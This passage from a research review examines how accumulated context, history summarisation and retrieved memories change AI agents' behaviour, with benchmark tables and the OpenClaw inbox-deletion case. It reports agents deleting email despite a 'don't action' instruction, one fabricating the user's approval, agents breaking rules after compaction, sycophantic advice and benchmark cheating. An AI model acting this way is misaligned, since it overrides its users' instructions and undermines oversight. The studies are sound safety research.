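Drift also depends on the setting. In a simulated emergency room where the agent ranked patients by priority, most models recovered from an inherited run, and only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift after a run under pressure.

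Someone reading the fund's transcript would easily see the bad trades but would find it harder to predict which models would copy them. Qwen3-235B did fairly well on a test of whether it puts the system message above a user's conflicting request, yet it still inherited the drift, so doing well on that test doesn't guarantee that a model will resist drift. An operator who plans to hand a task from a cheap model to a stronger one would have to test that pair, preferably on transcripts where the first model has gone wrong.

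### Beliefs and agreement with the user

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their position on a question, gave them something else to do, and then asked again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. They also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool implied a position. GPT-5's choices changed in 40.6% of cases and Claude's in 40.0%, so Claude's actions changed more often than its stated views.

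Reading is a better test of accidental influence than debate, where some change is unsurprising because the other side is openly trying to change the model's position. The models read long texts by political and historical figures, then answered survey questions on topics such as gun control. Grok 4 changed its answer in 27.2% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4 in 18.4% and GPT-5 in 13.5%. Stated views tended to move toward the text's politics. When GPT-5 did web research instead, it changed only 1.7% of its answers, which suggests that little of the 13.5% was ordinary variation between runs.

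Deleting the obviously relevant passages would not have removed this influence. On a smaller set of texts and questions, Geng and colleagues blanked out the 200 sentences most closely related to each question. Grok 4 still changed its answer in 90.0% of the tests with conservative texts, the same rate as with the full text. The researchers conclude that the overall framing matters more than specific information. However, when Grok 4 read only those 200 sentences, the rate was again 90.0%, so either part of the text was enough by itself. All of these models date from 2025, and current ones may behave differently.

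A conversation can also strengthen a model's tendency to agree with the user. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chatbot conversations from 38 people, who sent an average of 90 messages each. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts in which the person asking had been in the wrong, according to the Reddit forum where the stories first appeared. Another model, which agreed with human raters 81.5% of the time, classified a response as sycophantic if it never suggested that the user had done anything wrong.

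The table shows how often each model gave sycophantic advice with no history, and the change in percentage points when the researchers added either the raw conversations or a short memory profile distilled from them.

| Model | No history | With the user's conversations | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
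| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it was based on. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may explain much of the difference. The study also only compares having a history with having none, and does not track whether agreement grows week by week.

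Models adopted the user's political perspective only when they could infer it. In those cases, users rated the model's political explanations about 0.25 to 0.5 points closer to their own views on a four-point scale. Someone reading the conversations might have inferred the same perspective, so this influence is more predictable than the rise in agreement.

### Is it the pattern or the length?

Long inputs can make models less reliable whatever they contain, so some of these effects might simply be failures of attention. Serval's counting experiment shows that irrelevant text can distract a model. When he put a block of it before each record, the model miscounted in all 20 runs, although at step 100 the block made the prompt only about 14% longer. Without the block, the model never miscounted over 400 steps, even though the prompt grew far longer. The irrelevant text therefore caused the errors,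 and it contained no bad conduct for the model to copy.

The studies by Sinha and colleagues and by Feng and Radmard give the clearest evidence that pattern has a separate effect, because they changed the answers in the history while keeping its length and format almost the same. Arike and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of pattern on goal drift from the effect of distance from the original instruction. They replaced the transcript of the temporary goal with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift fell substantially on almost every measure, so distance was not the main cause.

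The researchers then restored the user messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. The more of these replies the agent saw, the more it drifted. They call this result only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. Random strings contain no example of pursuing profit, and an agent that copies them fails to use its tools at all, which is different from adopting the wrong goal.

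How much past conversations increase a model's agreement with users depends on the model. Jain and colleagues compared the effect of each user's real history with that of unrelated conversations of the same length. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, sycophantic advice rose by 12 points with the real history and 9 with the unrelated conversations, so most of the increase may have had nothing to do with the user. For Llama 4 Scout, it rose by 25 points with the real history and 15 with the unrelated conversations. Llama also produced gibberish with many of the long histories, which the researchers had to exclude, so attention problems may have affected the rest of its results.

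### Habits that fail to form

If transcripts can create bad habits, they might also teach an agent good ones. Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitMemBench*, tested whether models change their behaviour after an experience without a reminder. The benchmark has 100 items for each of three tasks, which take their names from psychology:

- **Procedural memory:** The model learns an unfamiliar rule from one to three examples, such as a tool that takes the destination before the source. After 10 to 15 misleading turns, it has to apply the rule to a new case.
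- **Priming:** The model reads a vivid passage, about an Arctic expedition for example, or a dry technical text. After two neutral turns it does a creative task, such as naming a product, and a judge model looks for traces of the theme.
- **Classical conditioning:** Over four turns, the model sees a cue followed by a bad result, such as a tool that fails. After two turns on something else the cue returns, and the model has to avoid the problem with its first action.

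DeepSeek-R1 scored highest of the 17 models, with 65.3% overall, followed by Qwen3-32B with 64.1% and GPT-5 with 63.0%. All of them scored far below the five doctoral students who took the same test. Adding an external memory system did not consistently help.

Models succeeded 75.0% of the time when the habit they had to learn was a preference, but only 17.6% when it was holding back from something. The conversations were only about 500 tokens long, so length is unlikely to explain the gap. A possible reason is that a record of failed attempts also gives the model examples of making the attempt. If an agent has called a broken tool four times, the transcript shows that the tool doesn't work, but the repeated calls may still make a fifth more likely.

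These results suggest that the agent would often keep using the tool after those four failures, although an overseer who read about them would reasonably expect it to stop. Adding an explicit instruction not to use the tool is safer, but that instruction then has to be kept during compaction.

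## What is lost when an agent's history is summarised?

An agent can follow an instruction such as "do not use this tool" only while the instruction is in its context, and summarising the history may remove it. Several studies from 2026 found that summaries tend to keep the task and the progress so far, but often leave out the user's rules about how to do the work.

### How compaction works

Most coding agents compact when the context reaches about 90–95% of the window, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). Inspect, a testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), uses 90% by default. If the model has a memory tool, Inspect warns it to save anything important before compacting, as UK AISI's *Compaction* explains. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes an option in which the application requests a summary at any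 time and keeps the most recent turns word for word.

The model doing the task usually also writes the summary. The harness gives it the transcript and a prompt that describes what to keep. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces two of these prompts. Anthropic's default covers anything that would help the model continue, such as the current state, next steps and lessons learned, but does not mention rules. OpenClaw's prompt has fixed headings, including one for constraints and preferences. The prompt in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, also lists constraints that should persist, as the fifth of six items.

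A summary has little room for an agent's history. When Wang and colleagues compacted histories of 100,000 tokens, the summaries written by language models averaged between about 350 and 860 tokens, depending on the model, the prompt and the type of conversation. Summaries of 10,000-token histories were nearly as long, so the longer a session runs, the more material has to fit into the same few hundred words.

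Summaries tend to drop standing rules first. Salle and colleagues suggest that this is because the model can continue without them and needs them only to continue correctly. The mail assistant from the earlier example could finish its remaining jobs without the rule against outside email, which is old and unrelated to the next step. An agent that forgets what it was building can also look at its files, but a rule that the user typed into the chat may exist nowhere else.

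### The Governance Decay experiment

Chen measured what happens next with ConstraintRot, a benchmark of nine tasks. Each session begins with a rule, continues with enough harmless work to fill the space allowed, and ends with a request the rule forbids. The request includes all the information the agent needs, so a refusal cannot be due to missing details. The agent replies with a single tool call, and a program checks whether that call breaks the rule, for example by looking for an outside email address.

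Five of the rules are company policies. They ban email to outsiders, require messages in English, name a channel for status reports, limit database work to one region and cap purchases at $100. The other four are safety norms that models often follow without being told. They forbid deleting production data, reading a secret key, disclosing a customer's social security number and turning off audit logging.

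With H for the history including the rule, r for the forbidden request and v for the probability that the model breaks the rule, Chen's measure of the damage is:

decay = v(summary of H, followed by r) − v(H, followed by r)

The model and the request are the same in both terms, so the difference comes from compaction. Chen ran seven models under seven conditions, with three runs of each task, or 1,323 episodes in total. The table shows how often each model took the forbidden action in the three main conditions.

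| Model | No rule stated | Rule in the full history | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All models | 47% | 0% | 30% |

No model broke a rule that was still in its full history. After compaction, the models broke the rule 30% of the time on average, though the rate differed greatly between models. With no rule at all, they did the forbidden thing 47% of the time (first column), so the rate after compaction was nearly two-thirds of the rate with no rule.

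DeepSeek and Kimi broke the rules more often after compaction than when they were never given the rules. Chen attributes this to the summary making the forbidden request look like ordinary unfinished work. But each percentage comes from only 27 runs, and DeepSeek's gap is six runs, so it could be chance. There is stronger evidence that compaction increases violations overall. In a larger test with five models and 54 runs per figure, it raised violations by 37 percentage points (95% confidence interval 31 to 43).

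Compaction raised violations of company policies by 50 points and violations of safety norms by only 6. Violations of the English-only rule rose most, by 67 points, while violations of the rules on social security numbers and audit logging did not change. Models are trained to refuse many requests that would violate safety norms, so losing the written rule makes little difference, and the smaller increase does not show that summaries preserve safety rules better. An operator who checks only that the agent still protects social security numbers could wrongly conclude that compaction is harmless.

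The effect also depends on where the rule appears. Chen tested three models on the five company policies and found no increase in violations when the rule was in the system message, which the harness did not compact. The increase was 50 points when the same rule was a user instruction, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool.

### Why the summariser matters more than the acting model

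Chen had another model judge whether each summary from five of the models still contained the rule. The agents broke the rule in 38% of the 315 cases where the summary dropped it, and in none of the 90 cases where the summary kept it. These figures include runs with an adversary, because text planted in an agent's context can make even a normally reliable summariser drop a rule.

This is strong evidence, but summaries that omit the rule might also be worse in other ways. To check, Chen tested GLM-5.1 with two summaries that differed only in whether they included the rule. GLM broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it and 0% of the time when the summary included it. GLM also never broke the rule with the full history of about 5,900 tokens in the context, so the length of the history was not the problem.

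A further experiment separated writing the summary from acting on it. Chen had three models write summaries and gave each summary to all three to act on. The table shows how often the agents broke the five company policies, with 15 runs in each cell.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acting | GLM acting | Claude acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

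GLM appeared safest in the main experiment because of the summaries it wrote, not because of how it acted on them. When it worked from DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the rules in 53% of runs. DeepSeek broke them in 93% of runs with its own summaries but in only 13% with GLM's. The acting model sees only the summary and the new request, so it cannot follow a rule that the summariser has left out.

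The acting model still makes some difference. With the same DeepSeek summaries, Claude broke the rules about a third as often as DeepSeek did. Once a summary omits a rule, the outcome depends on what the model would do without one. A more cautious agent does less damage, but it lacks the information that this company forbids outside email.

### Shorter summaries and repeated compaction

Chen then varied the length limit. As the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule dropped from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28% (from 20% to 65% for DeepSeek). Few real systems would limit summaries to 15 words, but even at 300 words about one summary in eight lost the rule.

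Long tasks usually involve several rounds of compaction, and once a rule is missing from one summary, it cannot return in the next unless someone repeats it. In Chen's test of repeated compaction, violations rose from 0% with no compaction to 78% after four rounds.

Some other methods of shortening the history have similar problems. The violation rate was 38% when the harness dropped the oldest messages and 36% when it summarised in layers, compared with 26% for an ordinary summary in the same test. Keeping the oldest and newest turns and cutting the middle led to no violations. This method works when the user states the rule at the start, as in these sessions, but would not protect a rule given halfway through.

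### Do the results hold elsewhere?

Chen is the study's only author, the tasks are synthetic, and the summaries had tight word limits so that there would be little room for the rule. Two of the seven models hardly changed. Their summarisers may be better, but the result also depends on the software. GLM broke the rules in 14 of 20 runs when Chen used the summariser from LangMem, a memory library for agents.

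Wang and colleagues, at Penn State and IBM, tested much longer histories. They inserted rules such as "use metric, not imperial" into real chats, tool-using sessions and research tasks of 100,000 tokens or more, then checked whether the rules survived compaction. On average, only 17% of the rules survived, or about 23% excluding two methods that use no written summary and kept almost nothing.

The results varied widely with the material. With OpenClaw's prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of the rules in research tasks but only 6.7% in the chats. Each chat history was made by joining many separate conversations, so a rule from the first could look irrelevant by the end. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested 126 rules that people had written in real GitHub issues, using coding sessions aimed at resolving those issues. No method kept more than 28.6% of these rules, although this test used only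 open-weight models.

A rule's wording and position somewhat affected whether it survived summarisation. Rules nearer the end of the history generally survived more often, perhaps because they were closer to the request for a summary. Marking a rule as important also helped, raising the survival rate for one summariser from 24.4% to 38.3% in the tool-using sessions. Repeating a rule helped too, but the benefit levelled off after about 30 repetitions.

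Salle and colleagues tested larger models on long programming tasks. In one benchmark, the agent had to rebuild an existing program under three rules: no copying the original, no using the internet, and no building a wrapper around the original. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. All of them used OpenCode's prompt, which explicitly asks for constraints.

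The average loss grew from 0.92 rules in the first summary of a run to 1.93 by the tenth. Some of that increase may be because the later summaries came mostly from the models that dropped more rules. At the lowest compaction threshold, Claude compacted about 5 times per run, compared with 15 for GPT-5.4 and 28 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Chen's test of repeated compaction is better evidence that losses build up.

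Everyday use looks less alarming. Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions in which people worked with Claude Code, and found 269 instructions that still applied when the harness compacted the transcript. The summaries kept 81% of them. But the losses followed the same pattern as in the experiments:

- Specifications of what to build: 6.2% lost
- Instructions about how to work: 35.9% lost
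- Limits on what the agent could change or do: 36.8% lost

This study shows that summaries lose rules, but it does not show that losing them caused bad behaviour. The agents that cheated on the programming benchmark started cheating before their first compaction. An agent that is already breaking a rule may also have less reason to include that rule in a summary, so the cheating may have caused the loss.

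Ordinary performance tests are unlikely to reveal the problem. Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed when Salle and colleagues made compaction more frequent, because the agents could recover most of what they needed from their files. Checking a summary against a list of rules is much more effective. One of the researchers checked 110 summaries this way and agreed closely with the model that judged the full set. An overseer cannot make this check if only the provider can read the summaries.

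### The OpenClaw mail case

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an OpenClaw agent to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent began deleting her email anyway. According to Ahmed's Fortune column, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (2026), Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

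In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Yue wrote that the same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which "lost my original instruction".

She was not certain that this was the full explanation. The agent's files had contained instructions to be proactive, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed some. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also presents the lost instruction as Yue's own account. A lost instruction would explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it carried on after she sent several new messages telling it to stop.

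Wang and colleagues tested whether compaction could produce this kind of failure. They gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, an inbox of 460 emails and nearly the same request as Yue's. The harness compacted the history once, at 100,000 tokens, using OpenClaw's prompt. A scripted user then told the agent to continue, without giving it permission to delete anything. The researchers made 20 summaries and continued from each one five times, wording the user's message differently each time.

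The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted email in 30 of the 100 continuations afterwards. It did so in 28 of the 75 continuations where the summary omitted the instruction to wait, and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it. The 100 continuations share 20 summaries, so they provide less evidence than 100 separate sessions would. The experiment also used a different inbox and perhaps a different model from Yue's, so it shows that her explanation is plausible but does not confirm it.

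### Putting the rule back

After the incident, Yue's agent saved her instruction as a permanent rule in `MEMORY.md`, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. Compaction does not summarise that file, so a rule stored there is much less likely to be lost than one in the chat.

Chen tested a more systematic version of the same idea, called Constraint Pinning. The harness keeps each rule outside the transcript, adds it back word for word after every compaction, and checks that the new context still contains it. Violations fell to 0% for all seven models. The pinned rule took up about 47 tokens and still worked when Chen pinned it alongside 15 unrelated rules.

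A reminder could make an agent refuse too much, so Chen also tested requests that the rules allow, such as sending an email to a colleague. Agents completed 99% of these requests when the rule was pinned, compared with 90% when it was in an ordinary uncompacted history.

Wang and colleagues also found that a restated rule can work better than the full history. They tested six rules in tool-using sessions and measured how often the agent complied, excluding answers that were too vague to judge:

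| What the agent received | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Full history without the rule | 27.8% |
| Full history with the rule | 73.4% |
| Summary of the history with the rule | 31.8% |
| Summary with the rule added at the end | 99.7% |

An agent with only the summary did little better than one with no rule. But an agent with the full history also broke the rule about a quarter of the time, probably because the rule was 100,000 tokens back. Avoiding compaction therefore doesn't fully solve the problem.

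The harness can restore a rule only if it first recognises it as a rule. On the joined-up chats, explicitly asking the summariser to preserve every lasting instruction raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% for one model and from 3.3% to 37.6% for another, so most instructions were still lost. Wang and colleagues had more success with a separate small model that reads each user message as it arrives and adds any lasting instruction to a list, which the harness then attaches to the summary. This kept between 90% and 95% of the rules, depending on the type of session. Because the small model reads only the user's messages, it would miss a rule in a policy document that the agent opened, and Chen's results show that compaction can remove such rules too.

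Some products already restore certain text, such as Claude Code. According to Anthropic, it reloads most of the content from the start of a session after it compacts the history, so a rule in an instruction file is more likely to survive than one given in the chat. But Anthropic warns that Claude treats these files as context, not as enforced settings. To block an action regardless of what Claude decides, the user has to set up a hook, a program that runs before the tool call and can stop it. A hook that rejects outside addresses would enforce the mail rule even if every summary omitted it.

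Restating the rule worked less well in the inbox experiment. When the scripted user repeated the instruction to wait, the agent still deleted email in 13 continuations, down from 30. In one of these, the agent wrote something that looked like the user's approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. One possible reason is that some summaries had changed the task as well as dropping the rule. The user had asked for suggestions about what to delete, but one summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam email. Adding the rule back to that summary gives the agent conflicting instructions.

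### What summaries add

A summary can introduce errors, which researchers have studied much less than omissions. Salle and colleagues found that summaries contradicted only 3 of the 269 instructions in the real coding sessions and omitted about 50. This suggests that contradictions are rare, but the count covers only users' instructions, not facts about the work such as whether a test passed or who approved a change.

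Many distortions would not look like contradictions. In an invented example, the mail assistant notes on 3 March: "Dana in finance thinks the contract is worth about £40,000, but she hasn't seen the signed copy." The summary shortens this to "Contract value: £40,000", which omits the date, the source and the doubt, and presents an estimate as a fact. If the assistant later puts that figure in an invoice, a person reading the summary would understand why but have no reason to question the number.

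The format of a summary can make this more likely. OpenClaw's prompt includes instructions to keep each section concise, list completed work with ticked boxes, and preserve exact file paths, function names and error messages. It has no instruction to record dates, sources or how certain each statement is. If the agent fixed a bug but never ran the tests, "fix the bug" could appear as a ticked box, and little in the summary would lead the model to check the fix in the next call.

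Ding and colleagues point out that a condensed record can omit the one date or identifier that a later action needs and still score well on general tests of recall. A condensed record can also remain after someone deletes the original. Ding and colleagues also warn that a summary written months ago can override newer evidence if the agent's search ranks it higher. If the summary has no date, the agent may not detect that it is out of date.

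## When does a retrieved memory change what an agent does?

An agent with thousands of stored memories may see only five or ten of them on a given call, usually selected by a search. A memory cannot affect the next action unless the search returns it. Even then, it may have no effect, or a harmful one because it is outdated, irrelevant or false.

### How a search ranks memories

Most vector stores compare texts by their embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a piece of text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. To compare a query q with a memory m, the store usually computes their cosine similarity:

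cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the lists' lengths as vectors, so only their directions count. For example, with made-up two-number embeddings, a query at (1, 0) has a similarity of 0.8 to a memory at (0.8, 0.6) and 0 to a memory at (0, 1). The harness then puts the k most similar memories into the context, which is called top-k selection. Omri and colleagues set the limit at ten entries per question in their comparison of ten memory designs.

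Similarity doesn't measure whether a memory is true or current. A question about where the user lives matches her old address about as well as her new one.

Some systems therefore add other factors. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes a simulated town where GPT-3.5 controlled 25 characters, each with its own record of events. The harness scored every memory as follows:

score = recency + importance + relevance

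- **Recency** is 0.995^h, where h is the number of game hours since the character last retrieved the memory. It falls to about 0.89 after a day and 0.43 after a week.
- **Importance** is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives each memory when the harness stores it. Cleaning a room got 2, and asking a crush on a date got 8.
- **Relevance** is the cosine similarity between the memory and the current situation.

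The harness rescales each factor so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It then adds the factors with equal weights and includes as many of the top-ranked memories as fit in the prompt.

Because recency counts from the last retrieval, every retrieval makes a memory easier to retrieve again. The rescaling also makes each score depend on the other memories, so one new entry can change the order of two old ones.

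### A worked example

Suppose the mail assistant uses this score and has room for only one memory. Memory A is a recent note that the user likes her emails sent promptly. Memory B is an old rule against sending contract drafts outside the company. The user writes, "Send the contract draft to our external lawyer."

| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: send emails promptly | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
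| B: no contract drafts outside the company | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

The search returns B, and the assistant refuses. Suppose the user instead writes, "Get this over to Priya today." Priya is the lawyer, but the message doesn't mention a contract or describe anyone as outside the company. B's relevance drops to 0.6 and its score to 1.6. If A's score stays at 1.7, the search returns A, and the assistant sends the draft.

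The final context shows a true and harmless note about prompt emails, with no sign that a rule scored 0.1 lower and was not retrieved. Someone who looked in the memory store would see the rule and expect the assistant to refuse. To explain what happened, an overseer needs a search log that includes the memories the search did not return.

### Four steps from storage to action

A memory has to pass through four steps before it changes what an agent does:

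- **Written:** the model or harness stores the information.
- **Retrieved:** a search, or a rule that loads everything, puts it in the context.
- **Believed:** the model treats it as true, current and relevant. This describes how the model uses the text and makes no claim about its inner life.
- **Acted on:** the model's answer or tool call differs because of it.

The chance that a memory gets through all four steps is the product of its chances at each step, given success at the earlier ones. If each chance is 90%, the memory changes the action about 66% of the time. Researchers can directly check whether the memory was written and retrieved, but they usually have to infer whether the model believed it from what the model does.

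Testing the last step requires the same comparison as before, between runs with and without the memory. An agent that makes an error with a memory in its context might have made the same error without it, as *Procedural Memory Under Change* (2026) points out.

### Recalled but not used

In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) tested recall and use of the same information separately. They hid 1,000 preferences and personal facts from 50 invented users in long conversation histories. Each appeared in three versions. In the explicit version, a user might say that she gets hay fever every spring. In the incidental version, she asks for help with an email that happens to mention sneezing. In the inferential version, she describes sneezing and watery eyes on windy days and asks for tablets that won't make her sleepy.

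After feeding in the history, the researchers gave each system two tests in separate sessions. In the "know" test, they asked a direct question, such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" In the "act" test, they asked for something that the preference should affect, such as a plan for a spring picnic, without mentioning the preference. To pass, the answer had to reflect the preference better than one from the same model with no memory. GPT-5 judged both tests and agreed closely with human raters.

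The main measure is the utilisation rate:

utilisation = preferences that passed both tests / preferences that passed the "know" test

The researchers tested 16 systems. Averaged over the three versions, even the best one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history in its context, acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall. GPT-4o-mini acted on 16.3% with the whole history and 54.6% with Mem0, a memory system that extracts short facts from conversations. This model therefore did better with a few relevant facts than with the whole history. The systems were least likely to act on recalled preferences about health and therapy, where a mistake could do the most harm.

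Feng and colleagues then examined 722 cases in which the Mem0 system recalled a preference but did not act on it. They first gave the model the original passage of conversation. If that failed, they gave it a plain statement of the preference.

| What fixed the answer | Where the problem was | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| The original passage | Retrieval | 30.7% |
| Only the plain statement | Comprehension | 53.0% |
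| Neither | Application | 16.2% |

Retrieval accounted for 48.7% of failures with explicit preferences, a larger share than with incidental ones. This is probably because the picnic request, unlike the "know" question, doesn't mention the allergy, so the search has less to match. For incidental preferences, 69.6% of failures were in comprehension, since the model had the email about sneezing but did not infer what it implied.

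All the separate memory systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so stronger models may fail in different places. The histories were also tidier than real ones, because each preference appeared in a single passage and little contradicted it.

Agents that use tools also sometimes fail to use what they retrieve. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) gave agents tasks such as issuing a refund for an amount agreed in an earlier session. In the hardest tasks, the user had since changed the amount. An embedding search put the latest value in GPT-4.1-mini's context in 55 of these episodes, but the agent used it in only 30. The agent may have used it slightly more often than that, because the automatic check sometimes missed values that the agent had reformatted.

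### When the facts have changed

In those tasks, the search often returned the old value beside the new one. Depending on the type of work, agents with an embedding search succeeded in 35–70% of tasks with a changed fact. Agents with a store that overwrote old values succeeded in 75–100%. Agents with both succeeded in 50–80%, because the search brought back the old values that the store had removed.

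Outdated memories can be worse than having no memory. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, ran 50 simulations in which a program had to choose the right tool for each task. The program remembered which tools had worked, and then the researchers changed which tool was correct without telling it. While the rule was fully reversed, success rates were:

- keeping every memory active: 0.210
- replacing an old memory only after a new success: 0.210
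- no memory: 0.309
- withdrawing a memory after repeated contradictions: 0.950

Replacement didn't help because the program kept following the old memory, so it rarely had a new success to record.

These figures come from a program with fixed rules, not a language model, so they show how the problem works but not how often it occurs in real agents. When Zhou and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to answer questions about changed facts, accuracy was 58.3% with every version of a fact kept and 89.0% with old versions withdrawn. Simply replacing the old fact with the new one also reached 89.0%, because each new fact was stated outright. The test did not include a run without memory for comparison.

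The paper gives a condition for when memory does more harm than good. Let ξ be the probability that the search returns an outdated value, η the probability that the agent follows it, and b the benefit from memories that are still correct. Memory is worse than none if:

ξη > b

If the search returns an outdated value half the time and the agent follows it 80% of the time, the correct memories have to raise success by more than 40 percentage points to make up for it.

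Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, provide stronger evidence about language-model agents. They had agents repeat each task over six episodes in simulated apps for payments, messages and similar jobs. After the third episode, they changed the underlying data without telling the agent. In one scenario, a phone number now belongs to a different person, so an agent that reuses the stored payment details sends money to a stranger. Ren and Zhang also ran the same tasks without the change as a control.

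Agents with ordinary retrieval memory scored 0.834 when nothing had changed and 0.184 after a change. Agents with no memory scored 0.689 after the change because they looked everything up again. The retrieval agents also took 143 actions on the wrong target, such as paying the wrong person, compared with one for the agents without memory.

The stored notes accurately recorded what the agent had seen, and they matched the request perfectly. A careful reader of the notes could predict the payment but would have to check the contacts app to know it was wrong. Ren and Zhang had the harness make that check by storing the facts each answer depended on and looking them up again before reusing the answer. After this change, the score rose to 0.706, and the agent acted on the wrong target only once.

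### Which version does the model follow?

If the context contains both an old fact and a new one, small details can determine which one the model uses. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with 468 real facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. A standard similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the questions.

Ranking the right version first did not solve the problem. Murshed compared two memory systems. For every question, both ranked the same statement first, but one had deleted the old versions and the other had kept them, so old versions could fill the next four places. The table shows how often a model answered correctly from each system's results.

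| Model | Old versions deleted | Old versions kept | Old versions kept, with dates shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 98.3% | 32.7% | 98.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 97.9% | 68.4% | 95.7% |

Since the top result was always the same, the other four must have caused the difference. An overseer who checked only the top result would rate the two systems as equal. Showing the year of each statement nearly eliminated the difference, but some memory systems do not return dates. Graphiti, another memory system, marked outdated facts as invalid when it stored new ones, but its default search ignored those marks.

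The date on a retrieved memory helps only if it is correct. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave Qwen3 models a current record, such as a calendar entry for Room B, and an old note that said Room A. They varied whether the note had a label, whether its date was older or newer than the record's, how official its source looked, and whether it came first or last.

The 8-billion-parameter model never followed a plain outdated note. Making the note look newer raised its rate of following it by 56 percentage points on average, compared with 26 points for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. Making the note look newer by a single day was enough to raise the rate. Removing the label raised the larger model's rate by 32 points, while an official-looking source raised it by only 14. These models are very small by current standards, but trusting the newer date is sensible, and a person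 might do it too. The risk is that a background process rewrites an old note and gives it today's date.

A model can also identify a memory as outdated and still fail to apply the new information. *STALE* (2026) found this in tests with 400 scenarios, where models also tended to answer as if the old fact were still true when the question implied that it was. According to Hu and Ramachandran, the best model in those tests scored 55.2%.

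Better retrieval cannot fix all of these failures. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash received all the evidence it needed for 306 questions and still got 36 wrong. Two judge models attributed 16 of those errors to following the wrong version of a fact, although human raters tended to find fewer such errors.

Deleting old information can also cause problems. *AMBER* (2026) compared agents that added to their notes during a long web task with agents that rewrote their notes at each step. The rewriting agents often lost the website's error messages. After a website rejected an action, they tried it again 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 for the agents that kept everything. An error message is usually still true two minutes later, so it is less likely to be outdated than an address from two years ago.

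Memory is also more useful when later work depends on earlier work. In *Leto* (2026), agents made six related purchases in a row. The paper's proposed memory system raised performance by 1.3 percentage points on the first purchase and 7.3 points on the sixth. It was the only system in the comparison that helped more often than it harmed in all five types of task.

### Memories that should not have been used

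A memory can be true and current but still not belong in the answer. For example, an assistant might remember that a user dropped out of a nursing course and bring it up when he asks about a headache.

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, tested 18 models on 500 cases. Each case had between 4 and 16 memories, all in the system message, so there was no retrieval step to go wrong. The median failure rates were:

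- **Irrelevant memories (200 cases):** 53% of answers let a memory from one part of the user's life affect an unrelated question.
- **Sycophancy (200 cases):** about 97% went along with a belief or self-image in the memory when the question called for an objective answer.
- **Useful memories (100 cases):** 16.5% failed to make full use of a memory that would have helped.

These rates overstate how often the problem occurs in everyday use, because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that caused failures. In the first two groups, they also counted a case as failed if any one of three answers was bad. Still, the memories themselves clearly mattered. Swapping them for memories from other cases cut the rate of irrelevant use by a factor of 2 to 12.

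Models that made good use of helpful memories did not reliably ignore irrelevant ones. Gemini 3 Pro missed useful memories in only 4% of cases but failed every sycophancy case. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rates of using irrelevant memories (4%) and of sycophancy (59%), but missed useful memories in 23% of cases.

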